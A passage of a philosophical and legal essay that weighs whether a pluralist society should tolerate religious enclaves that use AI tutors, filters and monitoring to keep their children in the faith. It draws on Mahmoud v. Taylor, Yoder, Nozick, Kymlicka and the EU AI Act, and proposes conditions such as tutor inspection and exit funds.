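The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) extended *Yoder* to ordinary public schools. The school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, had introduced storybooks with gay and transgender themes for children from kindergarten to fifth grade. At first it told parents when teachers would use the books and let them withdraw their children, but within a year it stopped. The justices held 6–3 that religious parents were entitled to a preliminary injunction. While the case continued, the board had to warn them about the books and excuse their children.

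The majority reasoned that a government burdens parents' religious exercise when it makes their children attend lessons that pose "a very real threat of undermining" the faith the parents want to pass on. It held that the board's claim to be only exposing children to ideas did not settle the matter, and that the parents' option to homeschool did not help the board's case. A school policy that imposes this kind of burden is lawful only if it serves an interest of the highest order and is narrowly tailored to it.

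Both cases limit what a government may require. Neither involved AI or decided what parents may do to their own children at home. The justices in *Mahmoud* assumed that young children are likely to accept a teacher's moral messages without question. If that is true of a teacher Eli shares with twenty-five other pupils, it is probably at least as true of one who has talked to him alone since he was four. But the Constitution's religion clauses restrain the government, not his mother, so the same assumption gives her more power over what he hears.

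If a state now required every homeschooled child to spend an hour a week with a tutor the parents hadn't chosen, Ruth could argue that the tutoring threatened to undermine Eli's faith. The state would have to show that a child's ability to question his upbringing is an interest of the highest order, a question neither decision settles.

American states vary widely in what they require of homeschooling families. Texas parents don't have to notify the state, while New York parents must file a plan and report on the child's progress every year. Stricter reporting would probably not reveal the problem with the congregation's tutor, because Eli would do very well in mathematics and English. To find it, an inspector would have to ask what Eli's lessons left out.

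European governments can restrict homeschooling much more than American ones can. Germany requires nearly all children to attend school. In *Konrad v. Germany* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint by Christian parents who wanted to homeschool their children. It accepted the German courts' view that society has an interest in integrating minorities and avoiding parallel societies. The homeschool scenario could therefore happen legally in Texas but not in Bavaria, unless German law changed or the congregation ran an approved school.

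### The Convention on the Rights of the Child

Most countries have ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989), though the United States has not. The elders and the geologist could each cite parts of it. Under Article 30, a child from a religious minority may practise the religion and enjoy the culture of the group with its other members. Article 14 protects a child's freedom of thought, conscience and religion, but also her parents' right to guide her in keeping with her developing abilities. Article 17 commits governments to giving children access to information from a variety of sources.

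Article 3 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry notes, that phrase can't settle much when people disagree about what a good life is. Asking what the adult Eli would want for himself as a boy doesn't settle it either, because the answer depends on which adult he becomes. He will be grateful for the tutor's work if it succeeds, but he may be furious about it if he gets away at twenty.

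Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives a child who can form views the right to express them on everything that affects her, and adults must give them weight according to her age and maturity. This is close to what Justice Douglas wanted in his partial dissent in Wisconsin v. Yoder, and it has the same weakness if a single tutor has formed the child's views.

In 2021, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child said that people should use filters only to keep harmful material from children, not to restrict their access to information. The elders think geology is harmful, so they could accept this rule and still filter geology out.

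### When strict upbringings stop failing

Lawmakers in Texas or Wisconsin might say that strict families are nothing new and that a free society has always put up with them. One reply is that those families often failed:

1. Free societies have let parents raise children very strictly partly because many of the children who had reason to leave did leave.
2. AI could make such an upbringing succeed almost every time.
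3. When part of the reason for permitting something disappears, the permission needs a new justification.

So the old tolerance of strict upbringings doesn't automatically extend to upbringings that use AI.

The first premise is hard to establish as history. The *Yoder* majority ruled for the Amish fathers and remarked that there was no specific evidence that the community was losing members, so those judges evidently didn't think they were permitting the upbringing because it would fail. People have also had reasons for tolerance that would still hold if every child stayed. Officials are bad at raising children, families need privacy to be close, and parents care enormously about passing on their faith.

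Some arguments for leaving strict communities alone do seem to rely on those communities failing to keep some of their members, though. Ben-Porath thinks the state should help adults who leave, for instance with a public fund for the education of former Amish pupils who later struggle to find work, rather than interfere in how these communities teach or try to make their children autonomous. She describes Franky, who grew up in the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous sect. The sect probably gave him little chance to develop his autonomy, but in his late teens he stopped believing its leader's teachings and left. Her proposal is reasonable if some people raised in such sects leave as he did. But a monitoring system might have noticed his doubts at fifteen and dealt with them, and he would then never have left and received the state's help.

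The first premise also needs a qualification. When a strict upbringing failed to keep children in the community, the failure was valuable because it mostly freed those who had reason to leave. Releasing 12% of the children by lottery at eighteen wouldn't make the upbringing more acceptable. Suppose that 150 out of 1,000 children would reject the community's life if they thought about it freely. In the past, perhaps 100 of them left, along with 20 others who were merely restless. Retention was then 88%, and 50 people remained in a life they would have rejected. If AI raises retention to 99.9%, only one person leaves, and at least 149 remain in such a life. The pastor would say that the AI has made them happy in it, but the AI also produced the approval he is relying on.

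For this reason, it would be silly to require a community to lose a certain share of its young people. Such a rule would punish a village whose young people stayed because it was a good place to live. It would make more sense to protect the ways someone like Franky can come to doubt and leave.

American judges have already considered something like the third premise. Police officers had always been free to follow a suspect's car along public roads, but in *United States v. Jones* (2012), officers had attached a satellite tracker to a car and recorded its movements for four weeks. Justice Samuel Alito, who later wrote the *Mahmoud* opinion, argued in a separate opinion that before computers, privacy had been protected mainly by practical limits, because following someone for weeks was difficult and expensive. He concluded that tracking a suspect for this long was a search under the Constitution,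 and he could reach that conclusion without deciding that a detective who tailed suspects in 1950 had done anything wrong.

### Whether success can be a wrong

Ruth may find this unfair. Her grandmother chose her children's books and friends and prayed every night that they would keep the faith. She didn't want each of them to have a one in eight chance of leaving. Ruth may ask how it can be wrong for her to succeed if it was all right for her grandmother to try.

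Succeeding in passing on values doesn't by itself wrong a child. If the grandmother had two sons, and one stayed and the other left, she didn't wrong the one who stayed by being more convincing to him. We also don't mind if some lessons succeed with every child. It would be a great success if a tutor taught every child not to be cruel. Swift thinks that teaching children to be honest and to treat others as equals is part of a parent's job, because these values concern what people owe each other. The argument therefore covers only ways of life about which reasonable people disagree.

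Hohl's distinction between influence and control gives a better answer. On her view, a mother who convinces her son has done nothing wrong, but one who tries to control what he believes has acted wrongly even if he leaves at eighteen. Many strict parents in the past were probably trying to control their children. Their neighbours tolerated it, and it did less harm than it might have because the parents weren't very good at it, whereas Ruth would be the first in her family able to control what her children believe.

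This test is hard to apply to parents who use AI, because Hohl's distinction depends on what they intend. If Ruth buys a tutor because its makers advertise that 99.9% of its pupils keep their faith, she is plainly seeking control. If she picks it because it teaches calculus well, and doesn't know that it removes doubts, she isn't seeking control, but Eli is just as cut off. Parents who lacked the power to seal off a child never had to think about leaving an opening, but a parent who has that power must find out what her tutor does when a child begins to doubt, and leave an opening on purpose.

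### Secular parents

Suppose two geologists in the city, both atheists, buy an equally effective tutor for their daughter Iris. It teaches her the correct age of the Earth. When she lingers over a story about a convent, it also makes the next day's lesson about cults. By thirty, she has never seriously considered whether there might be a God.

The argument applies to these parents too. Swift includes atheists among those who must not set out to settle a child's religious views, and Hohl's conditions apply to vegans as much as to Christians. The geologists could fairly say that they are teaching Iris the truth about the age of the Earth, and a tutor may teach established facts with confidence. But the evidence from uranium dating doesn't establish whether a life of prayer would be worth living.

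They might also say they are teaching her to think for herself. One test is what the tutor would do if she thought for herself and decided to become a nun. A tutor that helped her examine the decision and then accepted it would be teaching her to think. One that kept finding new reasons for her to reconsider until she gave up would be doing what Eli's tutor does.

In practice, the geologists' daughter will probably hear from more people who disagree with her parents, so a rule about outside influences would burden them less than Ruth. Ruth could fairly complain that such a rule falls mainly on families like hers. Hohl accepts something close to this, saying that respect for a child's independence goes with a broadly liberal outlook and that parents may not pass on views that require them to teach in an authoritarian way.

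### Three children in the congregation

Imagine the congregation lets its families choose among three kinds of lessons. Eli's tutor teaches only what the congregation believes. Joel's tutor describes rival views and rebuts each one. Naomi has the same tutor as Joel, but she also spends two afternoons a week with another tutor that the elders neither pay for nor control. All three children say grace at dinner and go to church with their parents.

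| Child | What the child hears about rival views | Likely response to a geologist at eighteen | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli | Nothing | Surprise, and possibly a quick change of mind | He may never meet a geologist |
| Joel | The congregation's account, followed by a rebuttal | A reply he learned at eleven | He may be unable to recognise a good objection |
| Naomi | What the people who hold those views would say | Familiarity, whether or not she agrees | The independent tutor may have an agenda too |

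Eli is in the worst position by most of the standards above. He doesn't know there is anything to choose between, so his situation fails even Galston's modest conditions. When he finds out, he may lose trust in his parents along with his belief in a young Earth. But Joel could be harder to reach than Eli, because lessons like Joel's can create an echo chamber, while Eli is only in a bubble.

If Joel's tutor admits that an objection is a good one, or says that the congregation has no answer yet, Joel is getting roughly the education of a thoughtful believer. If the tutor rebuts every objection, he knows more than Eli but may be no freer. A law that only required tutors to cover other views could therefore leave children like Eli better informed but no freer. The essayist Scott Alexander has proposed a compulsory class on other ways of life, which would have the same problem if the congregation's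 own tutor taught it.

Naomi is the only one whose upbringing meets Hohl's condition about outside influence. She may well stay, and if she does, her choice will be better evidence of whether membership is voluntary than Eli's or Joel's would be. But her parents reasonably worry that if one company supplied the independent tutor to every strict community in the country, it would have more influence over children than any church does, and it might regard losing one's faith as progress. A tutor that pushed Naomi to leave would be controlling her just as the elders' tutor controls Eli.

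A government could reduce this danger by letting parents choose from several independent tutors, including some whose makers share the parents' religion but don't answer to the community's elders. Inspectors could use simulated pupils to test whether each tutor helps contented believers as readily as doubtful ones. Parents might still object that any outside tutor undermines their faith, and in the United States they would have a serious legal argument under *Mahmoud*.

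What children are owed also depends on their age. Small children need to feel secure with their parents, and a four-year-old gains little from hearing the case for atheism. At six, Naomi might spend her afternoons only on stories about children who live differently. By twelve, she could ask about anything she liked. Her parents could reasonably look over her lessons at six, but if they read everything she wrote at fifteen, she would probably stop asking the questions that the tutor is there to answer.

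## Whether a pluralist order should tolerate such communities, and on what terms

The argument against enclaves ended with the premise that a pluralist order owes illiberal communities tolerance only because membership in them is voluntary. If that is true, the way the congregation's tutor raised Clare could end the congregation's claim to be left alone. But people also defend tolerance as a way to keep the peace, and as a precaution against governments that nobody should trust. Those reasons might protect the congregation even if none of its members had chosen it.

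### Nozick's framework

Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of a world of freely joined communities in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He could not believe that any one society would be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Yogi Berra. So he proposed a framework in which people may found whatever communities they like but may not impose them on others. A central authority stops communities from invading each other, settles their disputes and enforces each person's right to leave. The framework otherwise sets no limit on how strict a community can be.

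Nozick reached this proposal through a thought experiment. You imagine a world and the people in it, and they are free to leave for worlds they imagine themselves. A world is stable if nobody in it can think of another lasting world they would rather live in. Worlds compete for members much as firms compete for workers, so nobody can exploit the others for long. But you could escape this competition by imagining people who want above all to live in your world, even as abject slaves. They would never leave for a rival world, so you would never have to treat them better. Nozick rules out creating people with that wish, and also rules out giving them a past, such as a course of conditioning, that you know will cause it.

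An elder who orders an AI tutor because it keeps 99.9% of its pupils in the faith is doing something close to what Nozick rules out. But Nozick made that rule for imaginary worlds, partly so that his economic reasoning would work, and did not make it a law for real communities. The first difference he lists between the real world and his model is that we can't create the people we would like to live with. AI teaching would make that difference smaller than he had reason to expect.

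Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, points out that a real community's stability shows that it suits its members only if neither force nor the difficulty of moving keeps them there. He also suggests letting chance decide who lives in each imagined world, as a simpler way to stop the cheating. No real community can do that, but adult converts provide a fairly similar check, because the community did not form the wishes they arrived with. Ruth's decision to join at thirty is therefore better evidence in the congregation's favour than Clare's contentment. An enclave that kept all its children but never attracted a convert would give an outsider little evidence that it suits its members.

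Nozick opposed compulsory information programmes and waiting periods for adults who want to start a new community. He was much less sure about people who already live in one. He admitted that "if you don't like it here, don't join" is a stronger reply than "leave", because someone who has spent most of her life in a place has friends and roots there. He worried more about children. He thought somebody must ensure they learn what alternatives exist, but he saw that a community might think it vital for its young people never to hear about the sexual freedom of a place a hundred miles away. He left that conflict unresolved, but even his very permissive framework does not give the elders a right to keep Eli ignorant.

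Will Kymlicka is less permissive. He supports rights that protect a minority from outsiders' decisions, but objects to a group restricting its own members' basic liberties. Spinner-Halev (2001), in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State*, explains that Kymlicka would give immigrant and religious groups only modest rights, such as letting Sikhs ride motorcycles without helmets, and none that let a group deny its members' individual rights. Kymlicka thinks that national minorities such as indigenous peoples ought to be liberal too, but he is unwilling to force them. He thus separates the question of whether a group is wronging its members from the question of whether outsiders may stop it.

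On Kymlicka's view, the congregation may not keep a filter on an adult who wants it off. Ruth asked for hers, so it is hardly a restriction imposed by the group. Clare has never objected to hers, but whether it restricts her depends on the difficult questions about endorsement and exit raised earlier.

### Peace, past injustice and distrust

Scott Alexander's essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) makes the case for tolerance as a truce. Catholics and Protestants stopped trying to ban each other without agreeing on who was right. Such a truce is fragile because either side can get around it by claiming that the other causes indirect harm. For example, people may want to ban gay marriage because it might spread disease, or religious schools because their pupils might later commit hate crimes. These arguments never end, and the stronger side tends to win.

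The government could say of the congregation, "Their machines have made them want it," and the congregation could say the same of the city, where companies also use AI to shape what people want. The claim is convenient for both, which is a good reason to be wary of it, whether or not Clare consented to anything. But a truce between groups mainly protects each of them from conquest by the others. It doesn't entitle the elders to treat members however they like, and a rule that covered everybody's AI, including the city's, need not break the truce.

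Past injustice gives some groups a further claim. Spinner-Halev argues that a state which has oppressed a group can't simply announce that it will now protect the group's members from their own leaders. The group has no reason to believe it, and having an old oppressor impose reform is itself an injustice. Such reform also tends to backfire. In India, Muslims and Hindus live under separate family laws. A Muslim woman named Shah Bano said that her husband had thrown her out, and sued him for support. He divorced her in response and said he owed her only three months of support. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that he owed her more, and offered its own reading of the Koran. Many Muslims, who already felt besieged, saw the ruling as part of an attempt to absorb them into Hindu culture, and after large protests the parliament reversed it. When Egypt's mostly Muslim legislature later gave women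 more power to end a marriage, few people protested.

The congregation could not make this argument. Spinner-Halev counts a group as oppressed if the state or society violates its members' rights, severely limits their economic opportunities or discriminates against them considerably, and American homeschoolers don't fit that description. He says Protestant fundamentalists threaten their daughters' autonomy more than immigrants threaten theirs, because the fundamentalists have schools, camps and churches that shield a family from the mainstream. A Native American nation that used AI tutors to restore a language the government had once forbidden would have a far stronger claim.

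Even that claim has limits, since Spinner-Halev accepts intervention when a group denies its members physical safety or the means to live. He also tolerates lesser wrongs in indigenous nations partly because members can leave, and because people in a small group surrounded by a large one can easily see how others live. AI filters could stop them from seeing this. The nation could still object to being reformed by its old oppressor, but the objection would be harder to accept because its members would have lost one of their protections.

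Groups with no history of oppression also have reason to distrust the enforcer. A government that can correct every tutor in the country could decide what every child learns. The same AI that strengthens an enclave's hold on its members would also help a government supervise enclaves, and an official who abused that power could reach far more people than any pastor.

The fourth premise is false as stated, because a pluralist order can have reasons to tolerate a community that none of its members chose. But these reasons are mostly about who should intervene and how. They don't show that members are treated well, or that a community may use any tool it likes. Voluntary membership, by contrast, is a reason to think nothing needs to be put right. A community that can't claim its membership is voluntary may still avoid being broken up, but it has a much weaker case for refusing all conditions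 on that tolerance.

### The Archipelago and its bargain

Alexander's essay illustrates some possible conditions. A wizard opens up an uninhabited archipelago and offers a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservatives start one that shows only wholesome films. People who want to lose weight start one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the staff room. A central government, UniGov, prevents wars and stops pollution that harms other islands. It also bans colonies from broadcasting to others that don't want to listen, so each colony decides how much it hears from outside.

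In return, UniGov guarantees that anyone can leave. If a girl in a Christian colony turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian, she can go to an embassy and get a free flight to somewhere that suits her better. If anybody uses the slightest coercion to keep her, UniGov burns the city down. Because a child may not know she can leave, or may think leaving would betray her family, every child must take a class from a UniGov representative, who describes the other colonies and explains how to reach the embassy.

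AI could let a colony keep its side of this bargain and still defeat its purpose. UniGov punishes coercion, but the pastor's congregation doesn't coerce anyone. The class might take a few hours a week, while the AI tutor can teach Eli throughout the rest of childhood. The evening before each class, it could tell Eli what the representative would say and why not to believe it.

Alexander also expects the threat of departures to restrain bad rulers. If workers keep leaving a factory for a better one, its owners eventually have to improve conditions. But elders who live on what machines produce don't need workers, so they could let unhappy members go and change nothing for those who stay.

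We can't repair the bargain just by abolishing the right to block outside media, because colonies would need that right even more if outside media became as manipulative as the homeschool scenario assumes.

Alexander doubted that people would use their freedom to leave, asking, "What if we held an exit rights party, and nobody came?" Americans can move to any of fifty states, and many prefer Canada's policies to their own, but hardly anyone moves for such reasons because people have homes, jobs and friends where they are. Alexander concludes that the Archipelago is not a practical solution, though he would like the world to become a little more like it. If even well-informed people who are able to move seldom do so for better rules, free transport won't do much for someone who has learned to fear the place they would move to.

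### Defences that become traps

Others would prefer not to settle on a final arrangement yet. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill uses "viatopia" for a stage that society passes through on its way to a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares it to a good education, which helps a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life. He provisionally suggests that a viatopia might include keeping many futures possible, helping people become able and willing to reflect on their values, and arranging debate so that better arguments win over time.

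A sealed congregation only partly fits this list. It adds to the variety of ways of life, and humanity might one day be glad that somebody had preserved the congregation's values. But it takes options away from Clare and tries to stop her from wanting to reflect. If a planner tolerated a few enclaves as insurance for humanity, Clare would bear the burden of a policy meant to benefit other people.

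*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) examines how what Nozick called a "meta-utopia", an environment in which people can try out many utopias, might work or fail after AI transforms the world. Ramsahoye sorts possible futures by how well communities hold on to their cultures and by how easily people and ideas can move between them.

| | People and ideas move with difficulty | People and ideas move easily |
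|---|---|---|
| Communities keep their cultures | Meta-dystopia: every community is sealed | Meta-utopia: communities stay distinct, and people can leave and join them |
| Communities lose their cultures | Cultural collapse: stagnation with no outside influence to end it | Monoculture: one culture spreads everywhere |

In the meta-dystopia, guards at the border might become unnecessary, because a state could use AI to produce citizens who never wish to leave.

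Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote part of Ramsahoye's article, explains why the meta-utopia would be hard to reach. A community that closes its borders and filters what its members see is safer from an aggressive culture, but it also traps its members, suppresses dissent and stops them from learning from others. Removing these defences gives members more freedom but can let the aggressive culture in. Aggarwal calls this the symmetry problem. Communities may each adopt such defences just to survive, even if no central authority orders them to.

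He thinks a safe middle course depends on whether defences can be selective, and nobody knows yet whether they can. Suppose that without a filter, 1,000 manipulative messages and 10 honest challenges to her faith would reach Clare in a year. A filter that stopped 99% of the manipulation and 10% of the honest challenges would let through 10 manipulative messages and 9 honest challenges. A stricter setting that stopped 99.9% of the manipulation and 90% of the honest challenges would let through one of each. The mix would be about the same, but Clare would hear almost no honest criticism.

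The elders would choose the stricter setting because they want to stop both kinds of message. A regulator who insisted on the looser one would expose Clare to nine more manipulative messages a year, any of which might do her serious harm. They could avoid this trade-off only with a filter better at telling manipulation from honest argument. A pluralist order would therefore have good reason to fund research on such filters and give them away, so that no community could claim to need a doctrinal filter to keep out swindlers.

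### Full tolerance, intervention and conditions

Under full tolerance, a government would stop violence and otherwise leave the congregation alone. This would respect Ruth's choice and avoid officials' mistakes, but it would not help Clare or Eli. It could also last indefinitely, because doubters would no longer leave such enclaves or press them to change.

At the other extreme, a government could close the congregation down, ban its tutor or take its children away. Ramsahoye would generally leave communities alone, but thinks targeted, non-violent intervention may be justified when an illiberal regime uses the principle of non-interference to trap its members. The case for intervening is clear if the elders lock someone in, but much weaker if the only evidence is that people are content and stay. Even a justified intervention could end in disaster. If officials switched off every filter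 in the village overnight, people who had never dealt with a manipulative machine would meet thousands of them in a week. Governments that forcibly assimilated indigenous peoples broke up families and banned their languages, and Spinner-Halev describes the results as absolutely disastrous.

A third policy is to let the community keep its doctrine, its schools and most of its filters if it meets certain conditions. The danger is that the conditions multiply until only liberal communities can meet them. A government could reduce that danger by regulating tools rather than beliefs, with rules for anyone who runs a doctrinal filter on adults or a system to detect disloyalty. The rules would apply equally to a church, an atheist commune, a political party and the company behind the city woman's AI companion.

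Who writes the conditions also matters. The contrast between India and Egypt suggests that people accept a change more readily from a body they see as their own. Ramsahoye favours a parliament in which AI systems represent different cultures. But if the elders instructed the congregation's system, it would represent their views and not those of Miriam, who wants women to preach. Elected delegates and a secret ballot might serve her better, though most of the voters would have had the same tutor.

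### What European law already forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if nobody intended this effect. A similar ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

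A prosecutor would have trouble applying the whole definition to a tutor that secretly removes the dates from an article about dinosaurs, even though this part might seem to fit. Clare never considered leaving, so she made no decision that she would not otherwise have made. Significant harm would also be hard to prove, because the Act's preamble mentions serious effects on physical health, mental health and finances in particular, and Clare is healthy, cheerful and solvent.

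The ban could more easily apply to a counsellor that told Daniel lies about the outside world until he signed over his guaranteed income. The Act doesn't impose duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a mother using an AI tutor at home might be exempt, but the company that sold it to her would not be.

Another rule bans systems in schools and workplaces that infer emotions from biometric data such as a face or a voice, except for medical or safety reasons. It would not cover a tutor that detected Clare's doubts from the questions she typed, and a court might not count religious doubt as an emotion anyway. European law could therefore stop some frauds by an enclave, but probably not the patient teaching that would do most to keep its members.

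### Possible conditions

Any condition that depends on members asking for something will not help those who have learned not to ask. Spinner-Halev gives an example that doesn't involve AI. Muslim couples in India may choose a secular marriage law instead of the religious one, but few do. They have to choose when they marry, when opting for the secular law may look like a sign of mistrust, and other Muslims may regard the choice as treachery.

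A private line to an outside AI system would have the same weakness, even if the elders could neither block it nor read the messages. Malki would probably have used such a line, but Clare probably wouldn't, and if her tutor warned her about it, avoiding it would become a way to show loyalty. The line could at least hide who uses it. If every phone in the village exchanged meaningless data with the outside system each night, nobody could tell which phone carried a real conversation.

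The line would also give whoever ran it a private channel into every closed community in the country. A government could use it to spy, a company to sell things and a rival church to recruit. Members should therefore be able to choose among several providers, and the outside system should discuss religion only if they raise it first.

Clare would benefit from independent inspection of tutors without having to do anything. Inspectors could test a tutor with simulated pupils. They should take the copy they test from a randomly chosen household, without notice, because the elders might otherwise give them a cleaned-up one. The bigger risk is an inspector who thinks religion is a delusion and finds fault with every religious tutor. A short list of questions would limit the inspector's discretion: whether the tutor marks what it leaves out, whether it describes people who left truthfully, and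 whether it reports a child's questions to the elders. The community could choose its inspectors from an approved list that included devout ones. Courts should also be able to review any order to change a tutor, because an official with the power to demand one correction could go on to demand more.

An exit fund would help people who want to leave but can't afford to. Nozick suggested that members could write a similar term into their contracts, requiring a community that changed its rules to compensate dissenters, who could use the money to leave. Suppose the congregation pools its members' guaranteed incomes and has to set aside a tenth of each adult's share. A woman who left at forty, after 22 years of adult membership, would take a little over two years' income with her.

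Clare would never claim the money. A fund would also attract swindlers, because a sheltered newcomer with two years' income and no friends would be easy to cheat. Monthly payments would be safer than a lump sum. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* raises the possibility that someone who leaves owes something to the people who paid for his education. The elders might try to deduct that debt from the fund, but lessons from an AI tutor would presumably cost very little.

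A year living outside would do more for someone like Clare, provided everyone went. If the year were optional and only three people in a generation of 300 applied, the whole village would know who the doubters were. If all 300 went at eighteen, going would not reveal anyone's doubts. The elders could still defeat the purpose by housing them all in one city hostel and leaving the counsellor running on their phones. The young people would therefore have to live among outsiders, with the counsellor turned off and the fraud guard left on.

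This is also the condition that a government could abuse most seriously. Sending a minority's young people away to learn how the majority lives is close to what governments did to indigenous children. Eighteen-year-olds are adults, and forcing them to leave home for a year would seriously restrict their freedom. A government could instead require the congregation to offer and pay for the year, and let each person refuse in a private interview with someone from outside the congregation. But the tutor could then teach its pupils to refuse.

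Limits on monitoring would restrict the elders without requiring anything of Clare. The law could forbid any system to search adults' messages for religious doubt or to pass on what adults tell a counsellor. Clare might then hear about a neighbour's doubts, even if she had none herself. The elders could go back to human informers, who miss a lot. They could also ask members to volunteer to be monitored, so the law would have to prevent the elders from controlling voluntary monitoring. Privacy would also protect people who beat their children, so the police would still need to be able to get a warrant, as they can elsewhere.

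The last condition is that every adult should renew their consent every ten years, as suggested for Ruth. Clare would sign a form without thinking, so she too would need the few months without the doctrinal filter and the counsellor. The elders might have the counsellor spend the previous year preparing her, while missionaries and advertisers from outside might concentrate their efforts on those months. Choosing each person's dates at random would make both harder. A hostile government might also repeat the process until people gave the answer it wanted, so one renewal should settle the matter for ten years.

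Ruth could object that all this is the kind of paternalism Nozick opposed. The objection has some force in her case, because she knew what she was joining. It has less force in Clare's, because Clare would be answering the question for the first time.

If a government could enforce only two of these conditions, inspection and limits on monitoring would be the best choices. Neither depends on what Clare already wants or makes her do anything. The year outside would probably change more minds, but it is hard to make effective without making it compulsory.

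### One enclave, many enclaves and a voting bloc

The congregation's obligations to Clare do not depend on how many other enclaves there are, but the number does affect how well the conditions would work. If there is only one enclave, anyone who leaves has an entire open society to go to, and the government has plenty of inspectors who were raised elsewhere.

If most people lived in enclaves, a woman who left one might have only other enclaves to join, and each might refuse her. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* describes communities that people can enter "if they are admitted", so a right to leave one community does not include a right to join another. Alexander's Archipelago addresses this with a neutral capital that accepts anyone. A world of many enclaves would need at least one such city, and would have to pay for it even if most enclaves disliked it. It would also need officials whom the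 enclaves trusted, although nearly every candidate would have grown up in one of them.

An enclave whose members vote could affect people who never joined it. Suppose an enclave starts with 1% of a country's population and its couples have six children each, while everyone else, including those who leave, has just enough children to replace themselves. After five generations, the enclave would make up about half of the population with 88% retention and about 71% with 99.9% retention. Large families account for most of this growth, but near-perfect retention could give the enclave a comfortable majority instead of about half the population.

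The homeschool scenario also raises the possibility that a country would give the vote only to people who were alive when AI transformed the world, to prevent power from going to whoever has the most descendants. A bloc with 4% of the votes would then win whenever about 48% of the other voters sided with it. If none of these voters ever died, the bloc might hold that position for centuries without changing its mind.

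Neither possibility would justify taking the vote away from members of an enclave. Whoever decided which citizens AI had shaped too much to vote could use that power to decide elections, and might exclude the city woman next. It would be safer to protect the right to leave, the limits on monitoring and outsiders' freedom of religion so that an ordinary majority could not remove them. The congregation could then vote for its own interests like anyone else, but could not vote away these protections or extend its rules to the city. A country that froze its electorate would have a harder problem, because Eli and everyone else born later would live under its rules without ever voting on them.
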